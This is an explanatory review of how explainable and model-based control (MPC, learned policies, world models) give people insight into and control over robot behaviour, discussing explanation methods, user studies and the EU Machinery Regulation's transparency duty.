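# Explainable and model-based control for robots: do they give people insight into learned decisions and control over them?

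## What does it mean to understand and control a robot that has learned its behaviour?

Explainable control and model-based control both aim to help people understand and direct robots that learn. Engineers can train a neural network to drive a robot arm, a drone or a delivery cart, but the trained network consists of numbers, often billions of them, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the robot will do next or why. Model-based control uses a model to predict the effects of possible actions and chooses among them, usually according to goals and limits that engineers have written down. Explainable control keeps the network and gives people information about why the robot acts as it does.

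Judging either approach takes some care with the words "understand" and "control", because between them they cover three abilities that need not come together.

### Learned policies and how engineers train them

A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, trained to turn a robot's observations into actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as π(A | o), the probability the policy assigns to each possible action A given an observation o. For a robot arm, the observation combines camera images, a written instruction and the current joint positions. The action A is often a "chunk", a short sequence of future actions that the network produces at once.

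One common way to train a policy is imitation. People steer the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the commands. Training then adjusts the network until its output for each recorded observation is close to the recorded command. Kadam and Parsa cite one system that learned fine two-handed skills from 50 demonstrations and another, π0, that used about 10,000 hours of demonstrations. Demonstrations record what the person did but not why, so the network can learn a different pattern from the one the person followed. For instance, policies that receive a long history of observations can learn to rely on cues that do not cause the correct action.

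The other common way is reinforcement learning. The robot takes an action in some state of the world, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, which is a number (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, the total of the rewards over time. Engineers write the reward and leave the behaviour to the search. Suppose a delivery robot earns points for reaching the lift quickly and loses points for touching anyone. That reward doesn't specify which side the robot should pass people on, so training may well settle on a side that nobody chose.

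Engineers also combine demonstrations with the robot's own attempts. A method called RECAP trains on both, along with corrections by experts, and gives the policy a measure of how much better or worse than expected each action turned out. Its developers applied it to folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. Kadam and Parsa report that it more than doubled the rate of work and roughly halved the failures on the hardest of these tasks.

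Many of the newest policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Developers start with a network that has learned from web data to relate images and text, then train it further to output movements. Most recent VLAs have three to seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Researchers have trained or evaluated them on single arms, pairs of arms, arms on wheeled bases, the humanoid Apollo, four-legged robots, drones and cars. According to *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), VLAs on mobile and legged robots often work as the top-level planner in a hierarchy, turning language into movements.

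VLAs are also in commercial use. Constantin (2026), in *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*, reports that the Polish company Nomagic runs one in its customers' working warehouses, and that human interventions caused by the robots fell by about half. This figure measures how often the robots need help. It doesn't show whether the people who help can tell what went wrong, which is what matters for understanding and control.

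### Planning with a model, and reading a policy

A learned policy can map observations directly to actions. For example, it can turn camera images into wheel speeds without any intermediate step labelled "person" or "minimum distance".

A controller that plans starts instead from an estimate of where the robot and a person are. It considers many candidate paths and predicts where both will be over the next two seconds for each one. It throws out any path that comes within, say, half a metre of the person, scores the rest for speed and smoothness, and picks the best. Model predictive control (MPC), a widely used version, repeats this calculation continually and carries out only the first action of the chosen path each time. If the robot swings left, an engineer can look up what the controller predicted for the path on the right and how that path scored. The prediction can be wrong, and the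 model that makes it may itself be a neural network.

Real robots often combine model-based and learned control. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe a spectrum from structured, model-based pipelines to fully learned systems, and write that combining them is often valuable in practice.

Some learned policies are readable themselves, because training produces a set of rules, a decision tree, an equation or a short program instead of a large network. Saulières uses the usual term "intrinsic" for explanations that come from the policy's own form, and "post-hoc" for those produced after training for a policy that may be unreadable. One popular post-hoc technique trains a second, readable policy to imitate the first. Of the 88 works that Saulières groups under interpretable policies, 54 learn a readable policy directly and 34 fit such an imitation.

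An explanation is faithful when it reflects the process that actually produced the action. If the rule "person within two metres, move left" drives the wheels, anyone who reads it knows why the robot moved. If the rule comes from a model that imitates the real policy, it describes that policy only as far as the two match, and even a close match in behaviour does not prove that the network uses the same reason. A faithful explanation can also be readable but still hard to understand, such as a decision tree with ten thousand branches, which is of little use to someone who needs an answer quickly.

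### Three abilities in one corridor

Imagine a wheeled delivery robot coming down a hospital corridor towards a nurse. About three metres away, it swings to its left, although there is more room on its right.

The nurse meets this robot every morning and knows it will swing left, so she keeps to the other side. She can predict what it will do next, but she does not know why it swings left and cannot make it do anything else.

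Last week the robot clipped a trolley during the same manoeuvre. An engineer replays the recording through the policy, edits out a bright reflection on the floor and finds that the network now steers straight ahead. She has found the cause of that failure, but she still cannot predict what the robot will do in the next corridor, which has different lamps. The fault will also remain until somebody retrains the network or covers the lamp.

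A porter presses "keep right" on a remote control, and the robot moves right early enough to make a difference. He has changed its behaviour as he intended without knowing where it had been heading or what role the reflection played.

The first two abilities make up insight, which is a person's tested ability to predict a robot's behaviour or find the cause of a failure. The third is human control, the ability to change what the robot does in the way intended and in time. A stop button halts the robot, but a robot stopped across a corridor may block a bed on its way to surgery, which is not what the porter intended. A porter who predicts a collision two seconds ahead still lacks control if the remote takes three seconds to act.

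The abilities help one another. An engineer who knows about the reflection should make better guesses about other shiny floors. How much this knowledge helps in new situations needs to be measured for each method. There is reason to expect it to help less than one would hope, because Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. The nurse's prediction is sound, but it rests on a hundred identical mornings and may be wrong once someone hangs a new poster on the wall.

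### How to measure them

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, propose tests that score what people do with an explanation. They illustrate the tests on a small grid game in which a soldier protects a villager from skeletons, but they report no trial with participants.

The simplest way to test prediction is to freeze the scene and ask participants which action the robot will take next. In the corridor the choices might be left, right, straight on or stop, and the score is the share of correct answers. Gyevnar and Towers point out that some actions are easy to guess, and that a robot with continuous movements has too many possible actions to list, so the experimenter has to offer a selection. They also note that a person who can name each next step may still miss what the robot is working towards over hundreds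 of steps. To test whether people understand that goal, researchers can train several policies on different rewards, show one of them in action and ask participants to pick its goal from a list. The experimenter knows the right answer because they know which reward each policy was trained on. Sub-goals, such as "get past the nurse", fall between single actions and overall goals, but there is no agreed way to establish a robot's true sub-goal, so researchers would have to label them by hand.

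To test whether participants understand the causes of a robot's behaviour, an experimenter can ask them what would have to change in the scene for the robot to act differently, then make that change and run the policy again. The engineer made the same kind of check by painting out the reflection. The test does not suit explanations that already contain the answer, as counterfactual explanations commonly do ("without the reflection it would have gone straight"). To test whether participants understand failures, the experimenter can also plant a known fault and count how many of them find it.

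Control is harder to assess with these measures. The closest ones measure how well a team of people and robots completes its task, how long it takes, and how often its members get in each other's way. Gyevnar and Towers note that a team's score can rise for reasons unrelated to the explanation. It can also rise because the robot improved while the person did nothing useful. In a direct test, researchers would specify the intended change beforehand, let the person intervene, and record whether that change followed, how quickly, and what else changed.

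All of these tests need a comparison group that sees no explanation. If people without an explanation already predict the robot correctly nine times in ten, the same score with an explanation doesn't show that the explanation helped.

Ratings are a common alternative and are easy to collect. In *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024) carefully developed a scale of 26 statements, which people rate from one to seven according to how far they agree, and refined it in studies with 1,223 participants. In the first experiment, people looked at pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station, then rated how transparent and acceptable they found it and how far they trusted it. The scale measures perceived transparency, as intended. But participants can strongly agree that a robot is predictable without ever having to predict what it will do,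 and people who feel they understand a robot can still predict its behaviour badly. Ratings of trust and satisfaction are even less direct measures of understanding. The nurse may trust the robot completely on the morning it hits the trolley, and may like it because it has a pleasant voice. Gyevnar and Towers would use such ratings alongside objective tests, partly because comparing the two identifies people who are confident but wrong.

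They argue more broadly that researchers should measure an explanation's *actionability*, which they define as its ability to affect or change human behaviour. Shifting attention from opinions to consequences seems right, but a false explanation can also change behaviour very effectively, and so can a true one that leads people to intervene when they should have left the robot alone. A supervisor needs calibrated reliance, which means accepting the machine's decisions when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Researchers who measure actionability therefore also need to check whether the change in behaviour was an improvement. Whether the explanation is faithful is a separate question that user studies alone cannot settle.

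### Developers, operators and bystanders

People can use information about a robot only if they can act on it. Developers have recordings, time and access to the training data, so learning that the robot's network reacts to reflections is very useful to them. An operator supervising the robot as it runs can stop it, redirect it or take over, so she needs to know what it is about to do, and whether that is normal, in time to act. A bystander mostly needs to step aside, so a light showing which way the robot will turn may help him more than any explanation of why it is turning.

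Sakai and Nagai (2021) make the related point in *Explainable Autonomous Robots* that the explanations existing techniques produce can help experts debug a model but may mean little to anyone else. In their example, a person asks a household robot for a cold fizzy drink and sees it head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The person might ask what it is doing, how a warm bottle will become a cold drink, and why it went there at all. "I will pour it into a cup and add ice" answers the second question, but a map of the pixels that most influenced the network would answer none of them. More detail would not help either, since a full account of every action would be more than a person can take in, and in a disaster response there may be no time to explain anything.

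### A legal duty from January 2027

The question will soon be a legal one for manufacturers in Europe. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies in general from 20 January 2027. Point 1.1.6(g) of its Annex III covers machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that works at varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, designers must adapt such a machine to respond to people appropriately and to communicate its planned actions, such as "what it is going to do ...", to operators in a comprehensible manner.

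The duty is limited, because motor vehicles, military machines and equipment for temporary use in research laboratories largely fall outside the regulation. The regulation also does not define "self-evolving", so it is arguable whether the term covers a robot whose network no longer learns after sale. An operator is anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. The nurse in the corridor does none of these, so she is at most an "exposed person", someone inside a danger zone, and the duty to communicate planned actions does not extend to her.

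Point 1.2.1 covers control separately. The control systems of these machines must not cause them to act beyond their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machines at all times to keep them safe. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended several AI rules in July 2026, did not change these points or the January date. It requires the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI systems to the same annex, to apply by 2 August 2028.

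Point 1.1.6(g) includes no test of whether operators understand what the machine communicates, and it does not explicitly require the stated reason to be faithful. On the wording alone, a manufacturer might comply by giving a reason that operators find clear but that has little to do with how the network produced the movement.

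## What can an operator learn from a controller that plans with a model?

A controller that plans can show an operator its predictions and scores, as well as which limits restricted the robot and how strongly. This information comes from the calculation that moved the robot, so it is more likely to be faithful than an explanation composed afterwards.

Operators may still struggle to use controllers that plan with a model. Chemical plants have run one kind, model predictive control (MPC), since around 1980. In 2015, Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues warned in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* that operators may turn MPC off whenever they do not understand its actions, sometimes for the rest of the shift.

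### From a measurement to a movement

The calculation begins with the state x, a list of numbers describing the situation at one moment. For the delivery robot in the hospital corridor, x might contain its position, heading and speed. An action u is a command to the wheels. A dynamics model f predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It can also use a forecast d of things the robot does not control, such as where the nurse will walk.

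Engineers also supply a cost ℓ and constraints. The cost is a number that rises when the robot does worse, for instance by falling behind schedule or swerving. The constraints are limits that every plan must stay within. The horizon n is the number of steps in a plan. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, 20 steps cover the next two seconds.

Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026), in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, set out the standard form of the problem. In slightly simplified symbols, the controller searches for the actions u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁ that

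minimise ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(xₙ₋₁, uₙ₋₁) + V(xₙ)

subject to

x₀ = the measured state

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ) for each step k from 0 to n−1

g(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ) ≤ 0 for each step k from 0 to n−1

h(xₙ) ≤ 0

The sum is the cost of the whole plan, and V adds a cost for its final state. The first condition starts the plan from the robot's actual state, and the second makes each later state follow from the previous one according to the model. The function g expresses the limits during the plan, and h expresses the limits at its end. For example, "Stay half a metre from the nurse" becomes the requirement that 0.5 minus the distance to her must not exceed zero.

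A numerical solver finds the actions, but the robot carries out only the first, u₀, before it measures its state and solves the problem again. If the nurse stops to answer her phone, the next plan accounts for her current position. Because the robot keeps replanning, it seldom follows any plan to its end. Even when the forecast is right, each new plan extends one step further than the last and may change course, so the path on an operator's screen may not be the path the robot takes.

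### Telling a limit from a preference

Suppose the robot's cost function is lowest at 1.0 metre per second, but the hospital caps its speed at 0.6 metres per second near people. If the controller chooses only the speed v, it minimises (v − 1.0)² with v at most 0.6. The solution is v = 0.6, the allowed speed closest to 1.0.

A Lagrange multiplier, written λ, measures how strongly the cap shapes that answer. It is the rate at which the lowest achievable cost would fall if someone relaxed the limit. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which the best plan satisfies under fairly mild assumptions, determine its value:

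- The solution respects the limit, so v ≤ 0.6.
- The multiplier is never negative.
- λ × (v − 0.6) = 0, so the multiplier can be positive only if the robot is right at the limit.
- The slope of the cost and the multiplier cancel out: 2(v − 1.0) + λ = 0.

At v = 0.6 the slope of the cost is −0.8, so λ = 0.8. Raising the cap by 0.1 would lower the cost from 0.16 to 0.09, a reduction of 0.07. The multiplier gives an estimate of 0.08, which is slightly too high because extra speed helps less as the robot approaches 1.0.

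Now suppose the robot has learned from cautious staff to prefer 0.6, so its cost is (v − 0.6)². It drives at the same speed under the same cap, and nobody watching could tell the difference. But the slope of its cost at 0.6 is zero, so the multiplier is zero too. An operator who wants the robot to hurry through an empty corridor can use the multiplier to decide what to change. Raising the cap will speed up the first robot, but the second will speed up only if someone changes its cost.

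Engineers often write limits as penalties instead. If they replace the cap with an extra cost of 4(v − 0.6)² for any speed above 0.6, the robot with a preferred speed of 1.0 settles at 0.68. That speed exceeds the limit, and the solver returns no multiplier for the limit because it is now part of the cost.

A full plan has a multiplier for every limit at every step, so 10 limits over 20 steps produce 200 multipliers. Doubling the whole objective function doubles every multiplier without changing what the robot does, and the multiplier for a speed limit is not directly comparable with the one for a distance limit because their units differ. An engineer can work with these numbers, but an operator needs a selection of them explained in familiar terms.

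### Why not pass on the other side?

Operators often want to know why a controller chose one action over another. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question for ships, using an MPC planner that generates candidate routes by altering speed and course. The planner scores each route on seven cost terms, which cover collision risk, the international collision rules, departures from the planned speed and course, and sudden changes. To explain its choice, the software compares the chosen route with an alternative, such as a turn to port, and finds the term on which the chosen route has the largest advantage. It then states that advantage in a sentence, using a measure navigators know, such as the closest distance to the other vessel.

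The same method would work in the corridor. Suppose passing the nurse on the left carries a penalty of 0.5 for closeness to her and 0.1 for straying from the route to the lift, while passing on the right carries penalties of 0.2 and 0.9. The robot would choose the left because its total is lower, 0.6 against 1.1, and the explanation would be that the left keeps it on its route. That explanation matches the calculation, but it omits that passing on the right would have given the nurse more room, which a supervisor might care about more.

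Jose and colleagues showed their display to four experienced marine officers, who studied four simulated encounters and accepted or declined each proposed manoeuvre. The officers' responses suggested that the comparisons helped them understand the system's objectives, especially with several vessels nearby, but could also add to their workload. A study of four people can provide useful early feedback, but it cannot establish that officers accept the right manoeuvres more often when they have explanations.

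The ship planner scores a fixed list of candidates, so its choice is the best on the list. Many robot controllers instead search a continuous range of paths, and they may choose left only because the search began there. Paths to the left and right of the nurse form separate groups, and no gradual adjustment leads from one to the other without passing through her. A solver that starts from a left-hand guess will usually return the best left-hand path, a local optimum, even if a better path exists on the right. Its multipliers show only what would improve the left-hand plan. To find out whether left was better, an engineer has to run the solver again from a right-hand guess and compare the scores.

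When no plan exists, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) explains the failure with irreducible infeasible sets, which are groups of conditions that cannot all hold together but can if any one is removed. For example, a robot 0.6 metres wide that must keep 0.5 metres from the nurse and 0.2 metres from the wall needs 1.3 metres, so it cannot pass through a gap of 1.2 metres. The operator can then relax one of the two margins or ask the nurse to step aside, and knows that changing the speed cap would not help. Sarwar's planners handle mixtures of discrete steps and continuous motion rather than MPC specifically, but the idea applies to any planner with explicit limits.

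### Turning the calculation into an explanation

Hierarchical Causal Abduction (HCA), a method by Naagarajan and colleagues, produces written explanations of decisions made by model predictive control (MPC). In their main example, a greenhouse is at 22 °C, below its upper limit of 25 °C, but the controller starts cooling now because the forecast sun would heat it to 28 °C within three steps. They compare HCA with LIME, a widely used technique that varies the inputs slightly and fits a simple formula to the changes in the output. LIME can attribute the cooling to the current readings, but these do not include the future breach that caused it.

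HCA draws on three sources of evidence. The first is the optimisation itself. The software picks the limit with the largest multiplier, scaled by a threshold for that type of limit, then removes it and solves the problem again. If the current action changes and the new plan would break the removed limit, that limit helped cause the action. This is an experiment on the actual controller, much like editing the reflection out of the delivery robot's recording. The second source is a map, drawn by experts, of physical effects such as sunlight raising the temperature and ventilation lowering it. The third is PCMCI, an algorithm that searches months of records for delayed dependencies, such as heating that follows a cold spell outdoors by two hours.

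The software then checks five types of reason in a fixed order, from safety limits to historical patterns, and keeps the first one the evidence supports. A language model writes up the result.

Naagarajan and colleagues tested HCA on a simulated greenhouse, a building's energy management and a benchmark chemical process, but not on a robot. They scored each explanation from 0 to 1 by how well it agreed with a human-annotated reference answer.

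| Application | Full HCA | LIME | HCA without physical map | HCA without PCMCI | HCA without multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse | 0.478 | 0.311 | 0.302 | 0.324 | 0.325 |
| Building | 0.394 | 0.225 | 0.201 | 0.216 | 0.258 |
| Chemical process | 0.406 | 0.356 | 0.393 | 0.415 | 0.391 |

In the greenhouse, HCA scored 54% higher than LIME, and removing any one source lowered its score by about a third. In the chemical process, removing the physical map or the multipliers hardly changed the score, and removing PCMCI raised it slightly, so these results don't support the claim that every source is essential. Tuning the multiplier thresholds to each application raised the score to 0.894 for the building and 0.880 for the chemical process. The method can evidently score much higher than it does in the table, but someone has to calibrate it for each new system.

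An explanation can mislead a grower by describing a preference as a safety limit. In one of the paper's own examples, HCA explains that heating on a cold morning keeps the greenhouse above a "minimum safety constraint" of 18 °C. According to the description of the controller, the hard safety range is 14 to 30 °C, and 18 °C is only the bottom of a comfort band enforced through penalties. The forecast without heating was 17.5 °C, which is within the safety range, but a grower who believed the explanation would think there was no room to save energy.

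HCA also sometimes mistakes a preventive action for a reaction to current conditions, the error it was designed to avoid. Naagarajan and colleagues report misattribution rates of up to 45% in the greenhouse, 30% in the chemical process and 15% in the building. Speed would also be a problem on a robot. Each explanation takes 0.7 to 1.4 seconds, which is fast enough for a greenhouse that replans every 15 minutes, but a robot moving at 0.6 metres per second would travel 40 to 80 centimetres in that time.

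Seven experts (four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists) rated the explanations 3.29 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.08 for usefulness, and agreed little with one another. Tests of whether plant operators make better decisions with HCA remain future work.

### Where learning enters

Engineers can learn almost any part of an MPC controller from data, and what people can still read depends on which part they choose.

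If a network supplies the dynamics model, the cost and the limits stay readable. An engineer can display the predicted path and see which limits shaped it, but not why the network predicts that the nurse will turn left. The multipliers are then correct for the predicted corridor, which may differ from the real one. (Some networks predict future camera images rather than positions, which makes a limit such as half a metre harder even to state.)

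When the cost function is learned, an operator can still read the controller's limits and predictions, but not the reasons one permitted path ranks above another. The operator can still use the multiplier to tell a limit from a preference, as in the speed example, but not to find out where the preference came from. The multiplier's size also now depends on a scale that the network learned.

Learning can also choose the controller's settings. Pershing, Stone and colleagues (2026) propose a system in which a language model turns an operator's request, such as "avoid overshoot", into settings for an MPC used in drug manufacturing. People can read the new settings and reverse them, but they may not know from reading a setting what effect it will have. Forbes and colleagues varied one weight, the penalty on changing the input, in a simple controller with one input and one output. They had to change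 it tenfold at a time, from 0.1 to 1,000, to get visibly different behaviour, and they report that even experts can struggle to find the right combination of several weights.

Operators lose the most when a network imitates the solver, usually to save computing time. *ExAMPC* (Allamaa, Patrinos and Son, 2025) does this for the SimRod, an electric two-seater prototype, in a detailed simulation of automated parking. The MPC steers, brakes and avoids obstacles, and a network learns to reproduce its whole planned path from the car's current state. The network solves no optimisation problem, so it yields no multipliers, and it respects the limits only as well as it has learned them. A network trained only to match the MPC's plans broke the limits in 8,113 of 57,632 test instances. Adding a penalty for violations during training cut that to 556. Engineers can recover more of the original assurance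 by using the network's path only as a starting guess for the solver, as Allamaa and colleagues suggest, or by placing a safety filter after the network.

They explain their learned models with SHAP, a technique that gives each input a share of the credit for an output. To check it, they changed the weights in the parking controller's cost and trained a model to predict the resulting cost from the car's state. When they raised the weight on speed errors from 3.1 to 20, SHAP gave speed errors more credit, and when they raised the weights on path errors, distance from the path became the dominant factor. This is good evidence that the method can detect a known change. They also applied SHAP to a simulated racing car, where it linked long computing times to fast rotation in tight corners, which is useful to engineers deciding when a backup controller should take over. They did not test whether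 the explanations helped anyone.

Pathak, Garg and Srinivasan (2024), in *Enhancing Understanding of MPC Control Actions through Explainable AI Approaches*, warn that explaining a model predictive controller (MPC) through a copy trained on its past data may lose critical information. They propose calculating each input's contribution from the MPC itself, which avoids that loss. They report no test with operators.

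When a controller has no optimisation problem to inspect, it is harder to explain its decisions without building an approximate copy of it. Yin, Lam and Watson (2026) build such a copy in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* by fitting IF-THEN rules to the controller's inputs and outputs, which can be done for any controller. They tested the method on a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, trained by reinforcement learning. Across four obstacle layouts, the rules accounted for 74 to 80% of the variation in how sharply the robot turned, compared with 24 to 29% for LIME's simpler formulas. The inputs that the rules marked as important also matched measured effects on the output better than those marked by SHAP or LIME, though the lead over SHAP was small on one layout.

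Yin and colleagues explain the absolute difference between the two wheel speeds, so their rules can explain a sharp turn but not its direction, which the nurse in the corridor would want to know. Their "simulated user experiments" are worked examples of how an engineer might use the system, with no participants.

### Is model-based control transparent by nature?

MPC is transparent because every decision can, in principle, be traced to a model, a cost function and a list of limits. Factory operators have had this kind of transparency for decades, but they have often found it hard to use. Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002), in *The MPC elucidator*, analysed how operators worked with such controllers and found that tables of numbers spread over several pages did not effectively support monitoring, diagnosis or control. They redesigned the display rather than the controller.

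The numbers are hard to use partly because the costs interact. Forbes and colleagues describe a paper machine in which two steam pressures control moisture at two points. After a disturbance, the second pressure reaches its upper limit. The controller then lets moisture at the first point fall below target to bring the second point closer to its own. An operator used to a separate controller for each point may conclude that the MPC has overreacted. This system has only two inputs and two outputs, and Forbes and colleagues expect the difficulty to be much greater in larger systems.

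They recommend showing operators where the controller predicts the process will go, highlighting the limits that keep a value off target, and discussing examples of correct but surprising behaviour. They want operators to rely on the controller appropriately as well as feel comfortable with it. Operators who don't understand the controller may switch it off when it is right, or hand all responsibility to it and blame it for every problem. *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC) and Human Operators* (Ranjan and Kaisare, 2020) notes that few studies had measured these difficulties systematically. It describes a simulated chemical plant that logs every keystroke and mouse movement so that researchers can measure them.

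A recent robot study also suggests that transparency varies among MPC controllers. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026), people rated three MPC modes on a seven-point scale. Two modes both averaged 6.35 for predictability, and averaged 5.65 and 5.80 for control. The third averaged 2.80 for predictability and 3.10 for control. The ratings measure people's impressions, not how well they could predict the robot's behavior, but the gap is large for controllers that all plan with a model.

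Longer planning horizons make the operator's task harder because the reason for an action may be a limit that the robot would reach only much later. The operator then has to judge the forecast as well as the action. If the model is wrong, an explanation can accurately describe the controller's calculation and still mislead the operator. For example, a controller that wrongly predicts a nurse will stand still can report that its planned path stays half a metre from her when she is about to walk into that path.

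Model-based control has an advantage here because its predictions are explicit and people can compare them with what happens. Forbes and colleagues note that many practitioners choose simple models for this reason, accepting some loss of accuracy. Such a model might have three numbers: how much the process responds to an input, how long it takes to start responding and how quickly it settles. Someone without expertise in control can judge whether these numbers are plausible and correct them by hand. Nobody can judge or correct the weights of a learned dynamics model this way, but an operator can still see from the log that the nurse was not where the controller had predicted.

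## Do learned world models show what a robot expects to happen?

Some learned world models can show a person a video of what they predict will happen before the robot moves. A video is much easier to understand than a list of multipliers, but it explains the robot's action only if the robot used that prediction to choose the action. Many recent robots act before the video is finished or never produce one.

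A world model is a learned model that predicts what the robot will observe next if it takes a given action. It does the same job as the dynamics model in MPC, but it often learns from camera images, so engineers do not have to list in advance what matters in a scene.

### How a world model learns

DreamerV3 is a well-known example. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, tested it on more than 150 tasks, including simulated robots, Atari games and Minecraft. If the delivery robot in the hospital corridor used DreamerV3, its world model would have five main parts:

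- A sequence model updates a hidden state h, a list of numbers that summarises what has happened so far. In symbols, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), where a is an action and z is the code described next.
- An encoder compresses the new camera image, together with h, into a short code z.
- A dynamics predictor guesses that code from h alone, without the image.
- A decoder turns h and z back into an image.
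- A reward predictor estimates the reward from h and z.

Training adjusts all the parts together, using recordings of the robot's own experience. It aims to bring the decoded image and estimated reward closer to the recorded ones, and the predictor's output closer to the encoder's code. It also adjusts the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict, but gives this goal a tenth as much weight.

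The trained model can then run without a camera. Given a list of actions, it uses its own guessed code at each step in place of the encoder's. In one demonstration, DreamerV3 received five images, then predicted the next 45 using only the actions as further input, for both a maze and a four-legged robot.

### Practising with a model, or planning with it

DreamerV3 uses its world model to train a policy, which Hafner and colleagues call the actor. The actor is trained on predicted sequences 16 steps long, and another network, the critic, estimates the return beyond them. These sequences consist of hidden states and codes, so training the actor doesn't require decoded images.

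When the robot acts in the real world, the actor picks an action from the current h and z "without lookahead planning". If the robot swings left past the nurse, an engineer can afterwards decode what the model predicts for going left and for going right, but the robot did not compare those predictions when it chose to go left.

A planner using the same model would compare both routes before moving, so an operator who saw the predictions would see what the robot had used to choose, as in MPC. But the scores it gave the routes would be as hard to interpret as any other learned cost.

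### How the robots of 2026 use predicted video

Many of the newest robot systems are world action models (WAMs), networks that learn to predict future camera images and robot actions together. Developers usually start from a network that already generates video. The chipmaker NVIDIA, for instance, plans to release a WAM called GR00T 2 by the end of 2026, according to NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?*

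The humanoid robot NEO depends most directly on predicted video. Its maker, 1X (2026), uses a world model to generate a video of NEO carrying out a written instruction. A second network, an inverse dynamics model, computes the movements that would produce that video, and the robot performs them. In January 2026, five seconds of video took 11 seconds to generate, and extracting the movements took another second.

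DreamZero, a world action model (WAM) from NVIDIA, generates video and actions at the same time and updates its actions about seven times a second. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) observed in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* that the robot's movements closely matched the video even when the robot did the wrong thing. Most failures occurred because the generated video was wrong and the robot followed it.

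That speed makes the video less clear to anyone watching. Video generators of this kind start from random noise and remove it over several steps. The fastest version of DreamZero uses one step instead of four, and its developers trained it to produce finished actions while the video is still noisy.

Researchers disagree about whether a robot needs predicted video while it is acting. The model in *Fast-WAM* (2026) learns from video prediction but skips it at run time. It performed about as well as versions that generate the future first, whereas removing video from training did much more harm. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found that robots generalise worse without any representation of the future, but that almost all of the benefit of having one comes from the first noise-removal step. *iWAM* (2026) similarly passes the video network's internal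 activations to the policy without generating a picture. *GlanceWAM* (2026), however, reports that using predicted images at run time gave a 7.8% gain on simulated kitchen tasks.

This dispute is about performance, but it also affects oversight. If robots work just as well without a finished video, developers who want speed have little reason to produce one. They can still generate a video for the operator's screen, but the robot will not have used it as a plan.

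### What an operator could see

According to NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs*, policies built on its Cosmos 3 model can already output a video predicting what the robot's cameras will see if it carries out the chosen actions. Before the robot turned in the corridor, an operator could watch a predicted video of the nurse passing on the robot's right.

To see the alternative, she needs a model that accepts actions as input, so she can enter "keep right" and compare the two videos. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes the τ₀ world model, which can either generate video and actions together or simulate the results of candidate actions.

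Previews are good at revealing that a robot is about to do the wrong task. When 1X asked NEO to pull a tissue from a box, the world model sometimes generated a video of the robot picking up the box instead. When the robot carried out a visibly bad video, it almost never succeeded. Generating eight videos and carrying out the best one raised the success rate on this task from 30% to 45%, and 1X notes that a person can choose the video.

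Rejecting a bad video gives a person some control over the robot, but only if she has time. NEO's slow generation gives her time to decide, but each chunk of DreamZero's actions lasts 1.6 seconds on a two-armed robot, and the next chunk is ready well before the current one ends.

### What would the world have had to look like?

A video of the alternative shows what would have happened, but not why the policy chose something else. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a reverse world model, which works backwards from an outcome to the scene that could have led to it.

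Suppose the robot is in state sₜ and takes action aₜ, but the user wanted a different action, a*ₜ. The forward model predicts the state s*ₜ₊₁ that the user's action would have produced. The reverse model estimates P(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ), the probability of each earlier state given the later state and the action. Given the user's action and its predicted result, it outputs a state s*ₜ in which the robot should have taken that action, and the decoder turns this state into an image. If the image shows the corridor without a reflection on the floor, the user has a clue about what to change.

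Singh and colleagues added this reverse model to DreamerV3 and trained it on the same recordings in reverse order. They then tested the images in an online study with 70 participants, 33 in a control group and 37 in a treatment group.

All participants watched a robot in a simulated kitchen fail to make coffee, or make it inefficiently. The recipes were deliberately strange, with ingredients such as lava, so that common sense would not help. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had made one change to the kitchen. Both groups saw a video and four snapshots from it. The treatment group also saw a generated image beside each snapshot, showing what the robot would have needed to see to act correctly. To name the cause of the problem, participants chose one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

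| Change to the kitchen | Correct with generated images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Needed object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Needed object obstructed | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Needed object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The difference was statistically significant in every scenario. The treatment group also reported greater satisfaction (p ≈ 0.004), more trust (p ≈ 0.03) and a lower workload (p ≈ 0.0001). They took about as long as the control group, averaging 3.55 minutes per scenario against 3.68.

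This is direct evidence of insight, because participants had to find faults that the researchers had planted. The gain in trust is less clearly a benefit, since the agent went wrong in every scenario.

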